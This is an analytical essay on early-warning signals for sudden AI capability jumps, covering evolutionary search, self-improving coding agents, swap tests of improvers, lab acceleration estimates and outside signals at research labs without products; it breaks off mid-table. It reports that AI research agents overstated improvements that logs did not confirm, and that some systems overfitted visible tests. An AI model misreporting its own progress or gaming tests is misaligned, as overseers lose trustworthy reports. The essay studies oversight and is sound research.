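A program ran faster if it evolved any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they match and a 0 elsewhere. Programs had to build every function from the only logical instruction available, NAND, which gives a 0 only if both inputs are 1. A function that needs at least *n* NAND instructions multiplied a program's speed by 2ⁿ. The easiest functions doubled the speed, while EQU, which needs five NAND instructions, multiplied it by 32.

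| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU had, if anything, a better chance of finding it by luck, because they tried about 21 million different programs on average, compared with 12 million in the populations rewarded for everything. Even with fifty failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions, and they reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps.

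In one population, the researchers traced the whole line of descent to the eventual winner. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful ones reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of those two came immediately before EQU, so the program's performance became much worse just before the jump. That mutation destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, but EQU depended on it and disappeared when the researchers reversed it. The next mutation added EQU and removed AND, for a net eightfold gain in speed. But a sharp decline is not a dependable sign of a coming jump, since EQU relied on a harmful mutation one step earlier in only three of the 23 successful populations.

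Testing only for EQU would have shown a long flat line and then a jump. In 19 of the 23 populations, a single mutation produced the jump. But the programs one step before it could already perform between four and all eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. In the population the researchers traced, 22 of the 35 instructions that EQU needed were also necessary for simpler functions. Useful parts had accumulated throughout the flat period, and the 50 failures suggest that the jump depended on them.

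This result favours Christiano's view that powerful systems have useful precursors, but these precursors were "useful" only in that the researchers chose to reward them. An AI laboratory could also reward its systems for skills that no customer wants. The result is also weak evidence about the laboratory Byrnes imagines, where researchers would be guided by a theory of the cortex instead of having to rely on random changes.

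### Obstacle courses that a program invents

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a search that generates problems while solving them. It begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. POET makes new obstacle courses by randomly changing old ones, trains a separate walker on each, and regularly tries walkers on one another's courses. It accepts a new course only if the walker assigned to it scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end and scores at least 230.

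The researchers then trained new walkers from scratch on three courses that POET had solved. The best scores from five attempts at each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because they lost 100 points for falling. Training on a sequence of courses that led gradually towards the target often worked at the easiest of three difficulty levels, but not at the two harder ones. When the researchers stopped POET from moving walkers between courses, it solved no courses at the hardest level.

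One walker on flat ground had settled into walking on its knees. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it learned to stand up and jump, and later copied it back to flat ground, where it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker. Few people watching the flat course would have expected the improvement to come from practice at jumping. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is "no way to predict where and when stepping stones emerge".

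Progress on any one course was much easier to follow. POET admits only courses on which a walker can already score something, so anyone with access could watch that score rise. Courses at the hardest level took an average of 2,178 rounds to solve after POET created them. A full run of 25,200 rounds took about ten days on 256 processor cores, so the average lead time was a little under a day. Someone who saw only the attempts to train walkers from scratch would have had no reason to think the courses could be solved.

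### When a program can score the results

Evolutionary search can be useful early, even though POET's walkers have no commercial value. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the better programs, and an automatic evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the new versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with high scores go back into the population.

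*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, faster matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's applications. A schedule that wastes slightly less computing time saves money even if it is far from optimal, so value rises with the score. AlphaEvolve also starts with a language model that can already write good code.

AlphaEvolve shows that evolutionary search does not have to look useless at first, but it is only a partial guide to open-ended search because each run has a fixed goal. Even with a fixed goal, someone has to find a good way to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

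### What an observer could log

Open-ended search gives less warning than ordinary training to people who measure only the distance to a final goal. Inspecting the intermediate results may give much more warning, since a computer can record every one.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 121 runs by four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The usual pattern was "jackpot-then-flat", and most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. The researchers also took programs from partway through runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical settings, using 24 trials for each. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best score of the entire run. The best score in one run was 0.521, but an intermediate program from that run reached 0.886 after tuning. Testing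 half-finished solutions with small adjustments might therefore reveal a gain before the search finds it.

How often a search reuses old solutions is harder to interpret. POET tested other walkers on a course roughly 19,000 times per run and found a better one about half the time, and the hardest courses depended on these transfers. In the coding runs, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. That share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, so frequent reuse can also mean that a search is repeating itself.

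The difficulty of solved tasks is a more natural measure of progress, and POET's researchers could calculate it from the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps and the roughness of the ground. Few other kinds of task have such a scale. *Enhanced POET* (2020) identifies the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress as a limitation of the original work. Scores can also mislead. Two of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied produced programs that overfitted the visible tests and generalised poorly to hidden ones on at least 30% of the programming problems tested.

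The system's own account of its progress is even less reliable. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 runs in which AI agents carried out open-ended research, such as improving another model's training. Logged results confirmed only 16 to 29% of the improvements the agents reported. The number of new ideas a run tries may be a better sign. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did, but the best run may already have been ahead by then.

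All these measures come from looking back at finished runs. To test whether any of them can predict a jump, researchers would have to fix a rule in advance and count its false alarms, as Howe did for induction heads. Digital organisms would be a good place to start. For example, a rule might raise an alarm when a population has evolved six of the simpler functions. In the original experiments, 27 of the 50 populations rewarded for all nine functions never evolved EQU, so there would be many chances for false alarms. Those experiments ran on a cluster of 64 Pentium III processors, so repeating them thousands of times would now cost very little.

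## Do self-improving systems give less warning?

The searches in the last section mostly proposed changes in the same way throughout. A self-improving system changes its own code, weights or methods and keeps the changes that help. Its improver, the part that proposes changes, can therefore also get better, and each improvement may make the next one easier to find.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "Intelligence Explosion" of machines designing better machines. In 1966 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted that rapid evolution would begin once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves, but wrote, "It is hard to say how close we are to this threshold." In the 1980s a program called EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb, but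 a person had to judge the results and discard the bad ones.

### A chain reaction of improvements

Suppose people make one improvement to an AI system, and each improvement helps the system find another *g* times as large. If the first improvement is worth 1 unit and *g* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *g*), as it was for neutrons in the nuclear pile. If *g* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table shows the total gain if the first improvement is worth 2 points on some test.

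| *g* | Gain in the second cycle | Total after 5 cycles | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 19.9 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 2,328 |

At 0.5, self-improvement adds modest gains that have almost stopped after five cycles. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a system called ECG-RSI whose gains shrank even faster. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third.

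At 0.9, the system looks like a successful but ordinary research project with slowly diminishing returns. Its second gain is only 0.4 points smaller than the second gain of a system at 1.1. On a test of 200 tasks, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 points, so nobody could use their first few scores to tell the two systems apart.

Crossing the threshold does not necessarily cause immediate explosive growth. If each cycle's gain is 1.1 times the previous one, the gains double about every seven cycles, which takes seven years if a cycle lasts a year and seven hours if it lasts an hour.

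The model treats *g* as constant, but the easiest ideas usually come first, so *g* should fall as a system uses them up. It also leaves out the experiments each cycle needs, which take time and computing power that a system can't create just by being smarter. A system could start above the threshold and drop below it long before becoming superintelligent.

Thomas Kwa, writing about Anthropic, points out that faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, for instance, even instant coding would at most double their output. Kwa presents this model as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree.

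### Systems that rewrite their own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a simple improver. It takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, without changing the language model. They scored each new improver by the average score of the programs it returned on other tasks.

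The main task was a noisy version of the odd-or-even puzzle in which a network must find the few bits that matter. The average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed methods, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the improver's own code.

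The starting scores were misleading. Before any self-improvement, the improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), partly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time. A laboratory that had tried the method only with GPT-3.5 would have had little reason to expect it to work with the next model. Even with GPT-4, the method had no obvious commercial value, since Zelikman and colleagues did not think the improvers it produced were better than those experts wrote by hand.

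Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied self-improvement to coding agents. A coding agent combines a language model with a program that gives it instructions and tools for editing files. Each agent studied its own failures and changed its own program to produce a new agent. The system kept every working agent in an archive, so later changes could build on any of them, even low-scoring ones. The language model again stayed fixed.

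After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also ran versions of the system with parts removed to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot figures in the table are for the 50 tasks the system used during its search.

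| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent proposes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

About 60% of the improvement therefore came without any change to the improver. Letting the improver change added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The system was fairly consistent on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

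Anyone following the Darwin Gödel Machine's best score on SWE-bench would have seen it rise many times during the two-week run. Its best agent matched a leading human-designed open-source agent but was worse than the best commercial ones. The system belongs to an incremental paradigm in the sense that the agents it produces get more useful as it runs. It is less clear whether anyone could have seen its improver getting better.

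### High scores and productive descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will be better at improving itself, since both involve writing code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. They did so for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for a similar system, SICA. They also tried a measure based on the whole lineage, which is the share of tests passed by an agent and all its descendants together. (For a fair comparison, they left out the agent's own tests and the branch that contained the best descendant.)

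| What predicts the best descendant | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Agent's own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Lineage measure, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 0.285 means that an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score, and even a correlation of 0.444 means only about 20%. Someone who watched the highest-scoring agents could easily miss a mediocre one whose descendants were about to overtake them.

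The lineage measure did better, but these correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the measure's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.512, not far above the 0.444 for SICA. The measure also provides less lead time, because it can't be calculated until an agent has descendants. Still, it was useful for steering the search. Starting from 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% in 517 processor-hours, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% in 1,231.

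### A better improver with a score of zero

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that sets what each agent works on, and the system could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Its system combines a program that does the task with an improver that can rewrite both that program and itself.

The researchers first ran the system on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the results to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. To test the improvers alone, the researchers froze them and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The gains are medians of five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

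| Improver | Task program at the start | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Original | Evolved on the earlier tasks | 0.100 |
| Evolved on the earlier tasks | Original | 0.620 |
| Evolved on the earlier tasks | Evolved on the earlier tasks | 0.630 |

Both task programs scored 0.0 on grading at the start. An ordinary test would have shown no difference between the original system and the evolved one, even though the evolved system's improver could produce a working grader in 50 rounds. The improver had learned, for example, to record which changes worked and to consult those records before making new ones.

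Part of the gain came from fixing the format, because the original program scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. When the researchers let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds, the system that started with the evolved improver reached 0.640 and the one that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evolved improver gave the system a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the final level. The researchers say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

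A self-improving system can also improve without leaving a record of scores. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several changes to their own program, compare the code, and combine the parts that fitted together. The system checked that each new agent ran properly but never tested how well it solved tasks. Its score on 60 tasks still rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, almost as high as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 86.7%, in less than an eighth of the time. An overseer could still test the saved agents, but would have to decide to do so and would have less time to act on the results.

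### The swap test

Rising scores are poor evidence that an improver is getting better, and sometimes poor evidence of any improvement. Suppose a system tries 99 changes that make no difference and accepts one whenever its score beats the best so far. By Chen and colleagues' calculation, it would accept about four of them by luck alone. If the agent's true pass rate on a 50-task test is 20%, the final score would be about 14 percentage points too high. This assumes that luck affects each score independently. Testing every agent on the same tasks usually makes the overestimate smaller. Such an overestimate may partly explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 38% on the tasks it used for selection but 30.7% on all of Polyglot.

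Errors in scoring can cause worse false alarms. An early version of STOP reported accuracy above 1,000% because a program returned its answers in an unexpected shape. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics system in which one change after another passed the tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds.

Even with accurate scores, we can't separate an improver's skill from the difficulty of its job. ECG-RSI's gains may have shrunk because its improver got worse or because little was left to improve. An unchanged improver may also suddenly make large gains when it reaches a system that is easy to improve. Chen and colleagues prove that if each system always comes with its own improver, no number of ordinary runs is enough to tell these explanations apart.

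A swap test can show whether a self-improving system has become better at making improvements. Researchers apply an earlier and a later version of the improver to identical copies of a starting system, with the same budget, and compare the results on tasks that neither version used. Chen and colleagues describe one such test of a system called MetaRSI, in which the original improver raised the system's score by 4.9 points and the updated one raised it by 7.2, or 47% more.

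This doesn't mean that *g* was 1.47, because the next round starts from a better system, which may be harder to improve. If the gain in each round is the improver's skill multiplied by how easy the system is to improve, then

*g* = growth in the improver's skill × change in ease of improvement

If the next round's improvements were half as easy to find, *g* would be 1.47 × 0.5, or about 0.73, which is below the threshold of 1. It would reach 1 only if the ease fell by no more than about a third. Researchers could measure the change in ease by applying the same improver to both the old system and the new one.

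Such tests suit early warning because they don't require a valuable product. Researchers can run them on small systems and toy tasks and detect a better improver before its products become impressive, as in the grading experiment. Chen and colleagues froze their survey on 17 October 2026 and did not count *Hyperagents* as a swap test, because the transfer they examined moved the task program along with the improver. The 3 November version of *Hyperagents* includes the test that moves only the improver, which comes much closer to meeting their standard.

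Few studies run swap tests, which compare an earlier and a later improver from the same start at an equal budget. Chen and colleagues found 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, meaning that improvements help to produce further improvements. Only 22% repeated the whole process and checked at least two of the runs with independent tests. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver, and 23 of those made some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test. The later improver did better in three of the four, and in the fourth, STOP, the result depended on the language model.

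A language model first read the studies for this survey, and it made many more errors than the human coder who checked a random sample. In that sample, the share of studies with independently tested reruns was even lower, at 14%. A separate coder checked the comparisons of improvers, so the figure of four is more reliable.

The results of swap tests can also be unclear. When researchers ran an improver discovered by the AIDE² system and one designed by people three times each, one reached 0.782 and the other 0.780, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. A test also measures only the most recent step. Self-improvement went from harmful to helpful with the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a developer would need to repeat the test with every new model. There may also be no separate improver to swap in a system that keeps its knowledge and its way of learning in the same weights.

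### Acceleration inside leading companies

Leading AI companies already use their models to help build better ones, although people still direct much of the work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published in November 2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

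In the gain-per-cycle model, doubled speed corresponds to a *g* of 0.5, because each unit of progress that people make leads to one more unit in total. This rough translation attributes the whole speed-up to AI, leaves out the help that AI was already giving in the earlier period, and assumes that past improvements have had their full effect. But it shows that a large and real acceleration can be well short of a chain reaction.

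OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the rise may also reflect changes in what they chose.

To see what such a share could mean for speed, suppose that agents do a fraction *s* of all research work in no time at all and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes faster by a factor of

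1/(1 − *s*)

The factor is 1.3 when *s* is 23%, 1.9 at 46%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. As with the reaction in the pile, the acceleration looks modest until *s* is close to 100%, so the share of work that agents can do gives earlier warning than the speed of research.

A straight line through OpenAI's two figures reaches 100% in early 2028. This forecast is much weaker than Fermi's because it rests on only two points and no theory, and because tasks of a few hours are not the whole of research. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If the slowest kind of work delays everything else, an average across tasks will overstate the acceleration.

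So if language-model developers are approaching a threshold, the approach seems to be visible, but mostly to the developers themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders received METR's conclusion without most of the data they would need to check it.

An earlier disagreement shows why the data matter. Anthropic's case in its February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its size and wording, and that the argument overlooked possible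 substantial acceleration at an earlier stage.

A company could run a swap test on its own research by asking last year's model and this year's to improve the same small training method with the same computing budget, then comparing the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait between models. That would leave time for the test, since a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks.

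The laboratory that Byrnes imagines could not learn much from a swap test of its own system, because the system would be unable to do research until late in its development. But the laboratory could use commercial language models to improve the system from the start. Measurements of how much those models speed up research would then be a warning signal for threshold paradigms too, though they would not show which laboratory was close to a jump. If language models made the team ten times as fast, Byrnes's upper limit of two years between the first impressive results and superintelligence would shrink to about ten weeks.

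## What can outsiders observe when a laboratory has no product?

Only people inside a laboratory can plot its loss or run a swap test on its system. Outsiders have to rely on what its investors, suppliers and staff reveal, which can be very little. The clearest current example of a laboratory with no product is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They planned to sell nothing until they had built superintelligence.

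### Two years of Safe Superintelligence

SSI has raised more than $7 billion at a $32 billion valuation without releasing any notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). For most of that time, its website had only a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to enough new hardware to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia (2026) said it had entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quotes him as saying the research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", which sounds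 close to the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

Nvidia's investment in SSI is better evidence than an ordinary funding round, because a technically expert company looked at the research before paying. But Nvidia's announcement mentions no results, and Nvidia had already backed SSI more than a year earlier, as Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025. Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying them, so Nvidia could profit even if the research fails.

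Outsiders can't establish the size of Nvidia's deal with SSI. Nvidia gave no figure, and Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, puts Nvidia's total investment at $8 billion.

A month after the announcement, SSI seemed about to release a model. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that its first model would come out that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at another of SSI's investors, wrote that he had just got access to what would be the year's most important new model. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that he didn't name the model but that people quickly connected it with SSI. Globes reported speculation that SSI had built a model that updates its own weights while it reads a document.

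On 26 October Rojas reported that SSI had still released no research or product, and no announcement seems to have followed by early December. The August alarm may have been false or just early. Its main sources were investors, who benefit from excitement about a company they partly own. Globes also reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress, so even a release could have been a response to that pressure rather than to a breakthrough.

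### The other laboratories with nothing to sell

Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Its founder, David Silver, worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and the company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It could plausibly be developing a threshold paradigm, since self-play came to dominate board games without earning any money first.

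Having no product is only a rough sign of the kind of research a company is doing. Flapping Airplanes, in San Francisco, has a couple of dozen staff and no product or revenue. It raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, four times its valuation nine months earlier. Its researchers want to train large models with less data and to waste less of each chip's time, and one of the founders argues that even a 10% gain per chip would be very valuable. If partial success is that valuable, the company is probably working on an incremental paradigm.

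Investors call such research-first companies neolabs. Rojas cites one count of more than 40 neolabs, which have together raised over $40 billion since 2024, and another of 29, which have raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of the neolabs studied sell anything. If that share holds for both counts, roughly 20 to 30 neolabs have large investors but sell nothing.

### Money and chips

Investment usually gives outsiders early warning, because investors in these companies are paying for years of research. But it is a poor guide to when a capability will appear, since they often invest on the founders' reputation before there are any results. A later investor who has seen the research should know more, but probably has only months or a year or two of notice.

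Nvidia's backing also doesn't single out SSI. Nvidia has a stake in Flapping Airplanes, and Nvidia announced a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab, a neolab that already has substantial revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that one of 25 neolabs without products is going to make a sudden jump. Suppose also that Nvidia would back that one with a probability of 80% and each of the others with a probability of 30%. The chance that a company Nvidia backs is the right one is then

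0.8/(0.8 + 24 × 0.3) = 10%

That is up from 4% without the signal, and it assumes that one of the 25 will jump at all.

A small laboratory could avoid this signal. Fifteen people costing $500,000 a year each could work for two years on $15 million, and the $13,000 training runs in Byrnes's low-compute case would add almost nothing to that. Flapping Airplanes' first round was twelve times as large. A $15 million round would be easy to overlook among the 3,497 comparable early-stage rounds at American technology companies in a database Rojas cites. A rich individual could also pay for the work without any funding round.

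Chip orders give less notice than investment but are better evidence of what a company is about to do. Thinking Machines Lab's agreement with Nvidia was for at least one gigawatt of hardware, with installation planned for early the following year. Since a training run would follow installation, a large order might come a few months to more than a year before a jump in capability. Most large orders will be false alarms, because ordinary language-model developers place them too.

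When a laboratory rents chips, its supplier has a record of the rental, but the public may not. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that SSI relied mainly on Google's chips before the Nvidia deal. The ten chips Byrnes imagines would not attract attention however the laboratory obtained them. SSI's wish for ten times more computing power is slight evidence that its method is less efficient than the one he has in mind.

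### Hiring, papers and silence

Hiring can reveal a laboratory's method years before the method works. In September 2026 six people updated their LinkedIn profiles to show that they had joined Ineffable as "cofounders". One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning there. He led the research in which a network discovered learning rules, so outsiders have good reason to think Ineffable may try to automate the design of its own training.

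Company records were less informative. Geordie Rose, a friend of Silver's, set up Ineffable in November 2025, and Silver became a director only in January 2026, after he officially left DeepMind. Anyone searching the British company register for Silver's name would have missed the company for its first two months.

Well-known researchers often change jobs, and Kahn describes a wave of departures from DeepMind, so most such moves will be false alarms. A laboratory would produce no hiring signal if its team were already complete, or if it recruited unknown researchers and asked them to keep their profiles vague.

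Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. SSI has never published research, so there was no such stop to notice. An observer could instead look for productive researchers who stop publishing, perhaps a year or more before a jump in capability. But they might stop simply because they joined a secretive company, and a laboratory could hide this sign by continuing to publish minor results.

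### Tests of fast learning and reports by staff

A new system might show promise by learning quickly, even before it knows anything valuable. Testers could look for this by giving it unfamiliar tasks, as in the meta-learning experiments. On Byrnes's account, this would give at most two years' notice if the first good result were already impressive, though a weaker result might come earlier.

Nobody outside SSI has published such a test. Globes quotes a researcher at the University of Toronto who said he tried a model from an unnamed, secretive company and it could recall everything he had written in 15 years. Recalling a large body of writing is different from learning a new skill, and he could not have ruled out that the model was trained on his work. Fast learning can also be narrow, as with the transformer that learned to classify clothing from 99 examples but came no closer to being able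 to run a business. And outsiders cannot observe fast learning if a laboratory refuses to let them test its system.

Staff can see what outsiders can't, including failed experiments and early results, so a report from them could come at any point in the research. Suppose each employee has a 2% chance per year of alerting an outsider to a coming jump, independently of the others. With *n* employees, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

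1 − 0.98^*n*

If each employee independently had a 2% chance of talking to outsiders, the chance that at least one would talk is about 64% for SSI, which has more than 50 staff, and 26% for a team of fifteen. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and shares in the company give all of them the same reason to stay quiet.

Unexplained departures are much weaker evidence. Gross was SSI's chief executive when he left for Meta in 2025. An outsider might have inferred that the research was going badly, or that Meta had made a very good offer. A year later, Nvidia looked at the research and invested more.

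Even people with complete access may be unable to tell what is happening. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A worried employee at a neolab would probably be at least as uncertain, so some sincere reports would be false alarms.

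### How many false alarms would a search of research papers produce?

A government could also search published research for signs of a coming jump in AI capability. Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 that the preprint server arXiv had received 42,152 papers across all fields in October. If an automatic screen wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce about 420 false alarms a month.

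Suppose one paper every five years gives real warning of a jump in capability, and the screen always catches it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the screen would also flag about 25,000 ordinary papers for every real warning. To limit false alarms to one a month, it could wrongly flag no more than one paper in 42,000. Even 1% may be optimistic. Howe's tests could not rule out a rate of 9% for an alarm built around one well-understood circuit, and predicting a jump from the text of a paper is much harder.

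| Papers searched each month | False alarms at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields: 42,152 | 422 | 42 | 4 |
| AI only, if AI is a quarter of the total: 10,538 | 105 | 11 | 1 |

The quarter is an assumption for illustration. Narrowing the search would also remove neuroscience papers, where the missing theory of the cortex might appear.

Whether 420 false alarms a month is too many depends on how the flagged papers are handled. If a specialist needs two hours to check each one, the work would take about 840 hours a month, or roughly five full-time jobs, which a government could easily afford. If the specialists mistakenly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, about four a month would remain. Telephoning four research groups a month would be reasonable, but ordering them to stop work would mean about 250 mistaken orders for every correct one.

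That calculation assumes that the specialists' mistakes are unrelated to the screen's. In practice, a striking graph that causes the screen to err may mislead the specialists too. Any search of papers would also miss a laboratory like SSI, which publishes nothing.

### How long had OpenAI's staff known?

Companies that sell incremental products can also keep important progress private for months. The loss figures that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 allow a rough estimate of the delay. thezvi dates the improvement in loss to GPT-5.3, and Epoch AI lists GPT-5.3 Codex as released on 5 February. Pretraining finishes before release, so OpenAI could have measured the first improved loss at least 290 days before publishing the figures.

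The staff may not have recognised a trend that early. GPT-4.5's loss was about as good as that of the much later GPT-5.5, but the loss of GPT-5.2, which came between them, was close to GPT-4's again. Announcing an acceleration after GPT-4.5 would have been a false alarm, so a careful researcher might have waited for a second or third good result in 2026.

OpenAI's leaders did give hints. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that when GPT-5.5 came out, Pachocki told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model as the result of two years of research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) dates similar remarks by Brockman to about March and argues that METR's graph mostly fits what people already knew. By gw's account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale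 up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months.

If gw is right, attentive outsiders had about eight months' notice that something was improving. But gw offered the explanation after seeing the data, and executives promise great improvements whether or not they are coming. Outsiders could not have calculated from the remarks that loss was falling seven times faster than before. Some doubt remains even now, because OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text. thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it.

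Testing the products would not have revealed the change either. On 5 December METR proposed that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which would explain why OpenAI's loss shows a break in trend while two capability indices do not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas solving a problem usually takes many.

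Outside tests did detect a different acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that continues into late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the public Epoch Capabilities Index shows, without any internal data, that progress in Anthropic's models roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Outsiders could see this because Anthropic kept releasing models that anyone could test.

OpenAI's decision also prompted Kaplan to publish Anthropic's own loss curve twelve days later, "responding in kind". A neolab with an unfamiliar method might have no comparable figure to publish, since a system that doesn't predict text has no text-prediction loss.

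### Which signals remain without revenue?

No laboratory has yet made the kind of jump that Byrnes predicts, so the lead times in the table are rough guesses based on the cases above.

| Signal | Possible lead time | A company like SSI | Fifteen people with ten chips |
|---|---|---|---|
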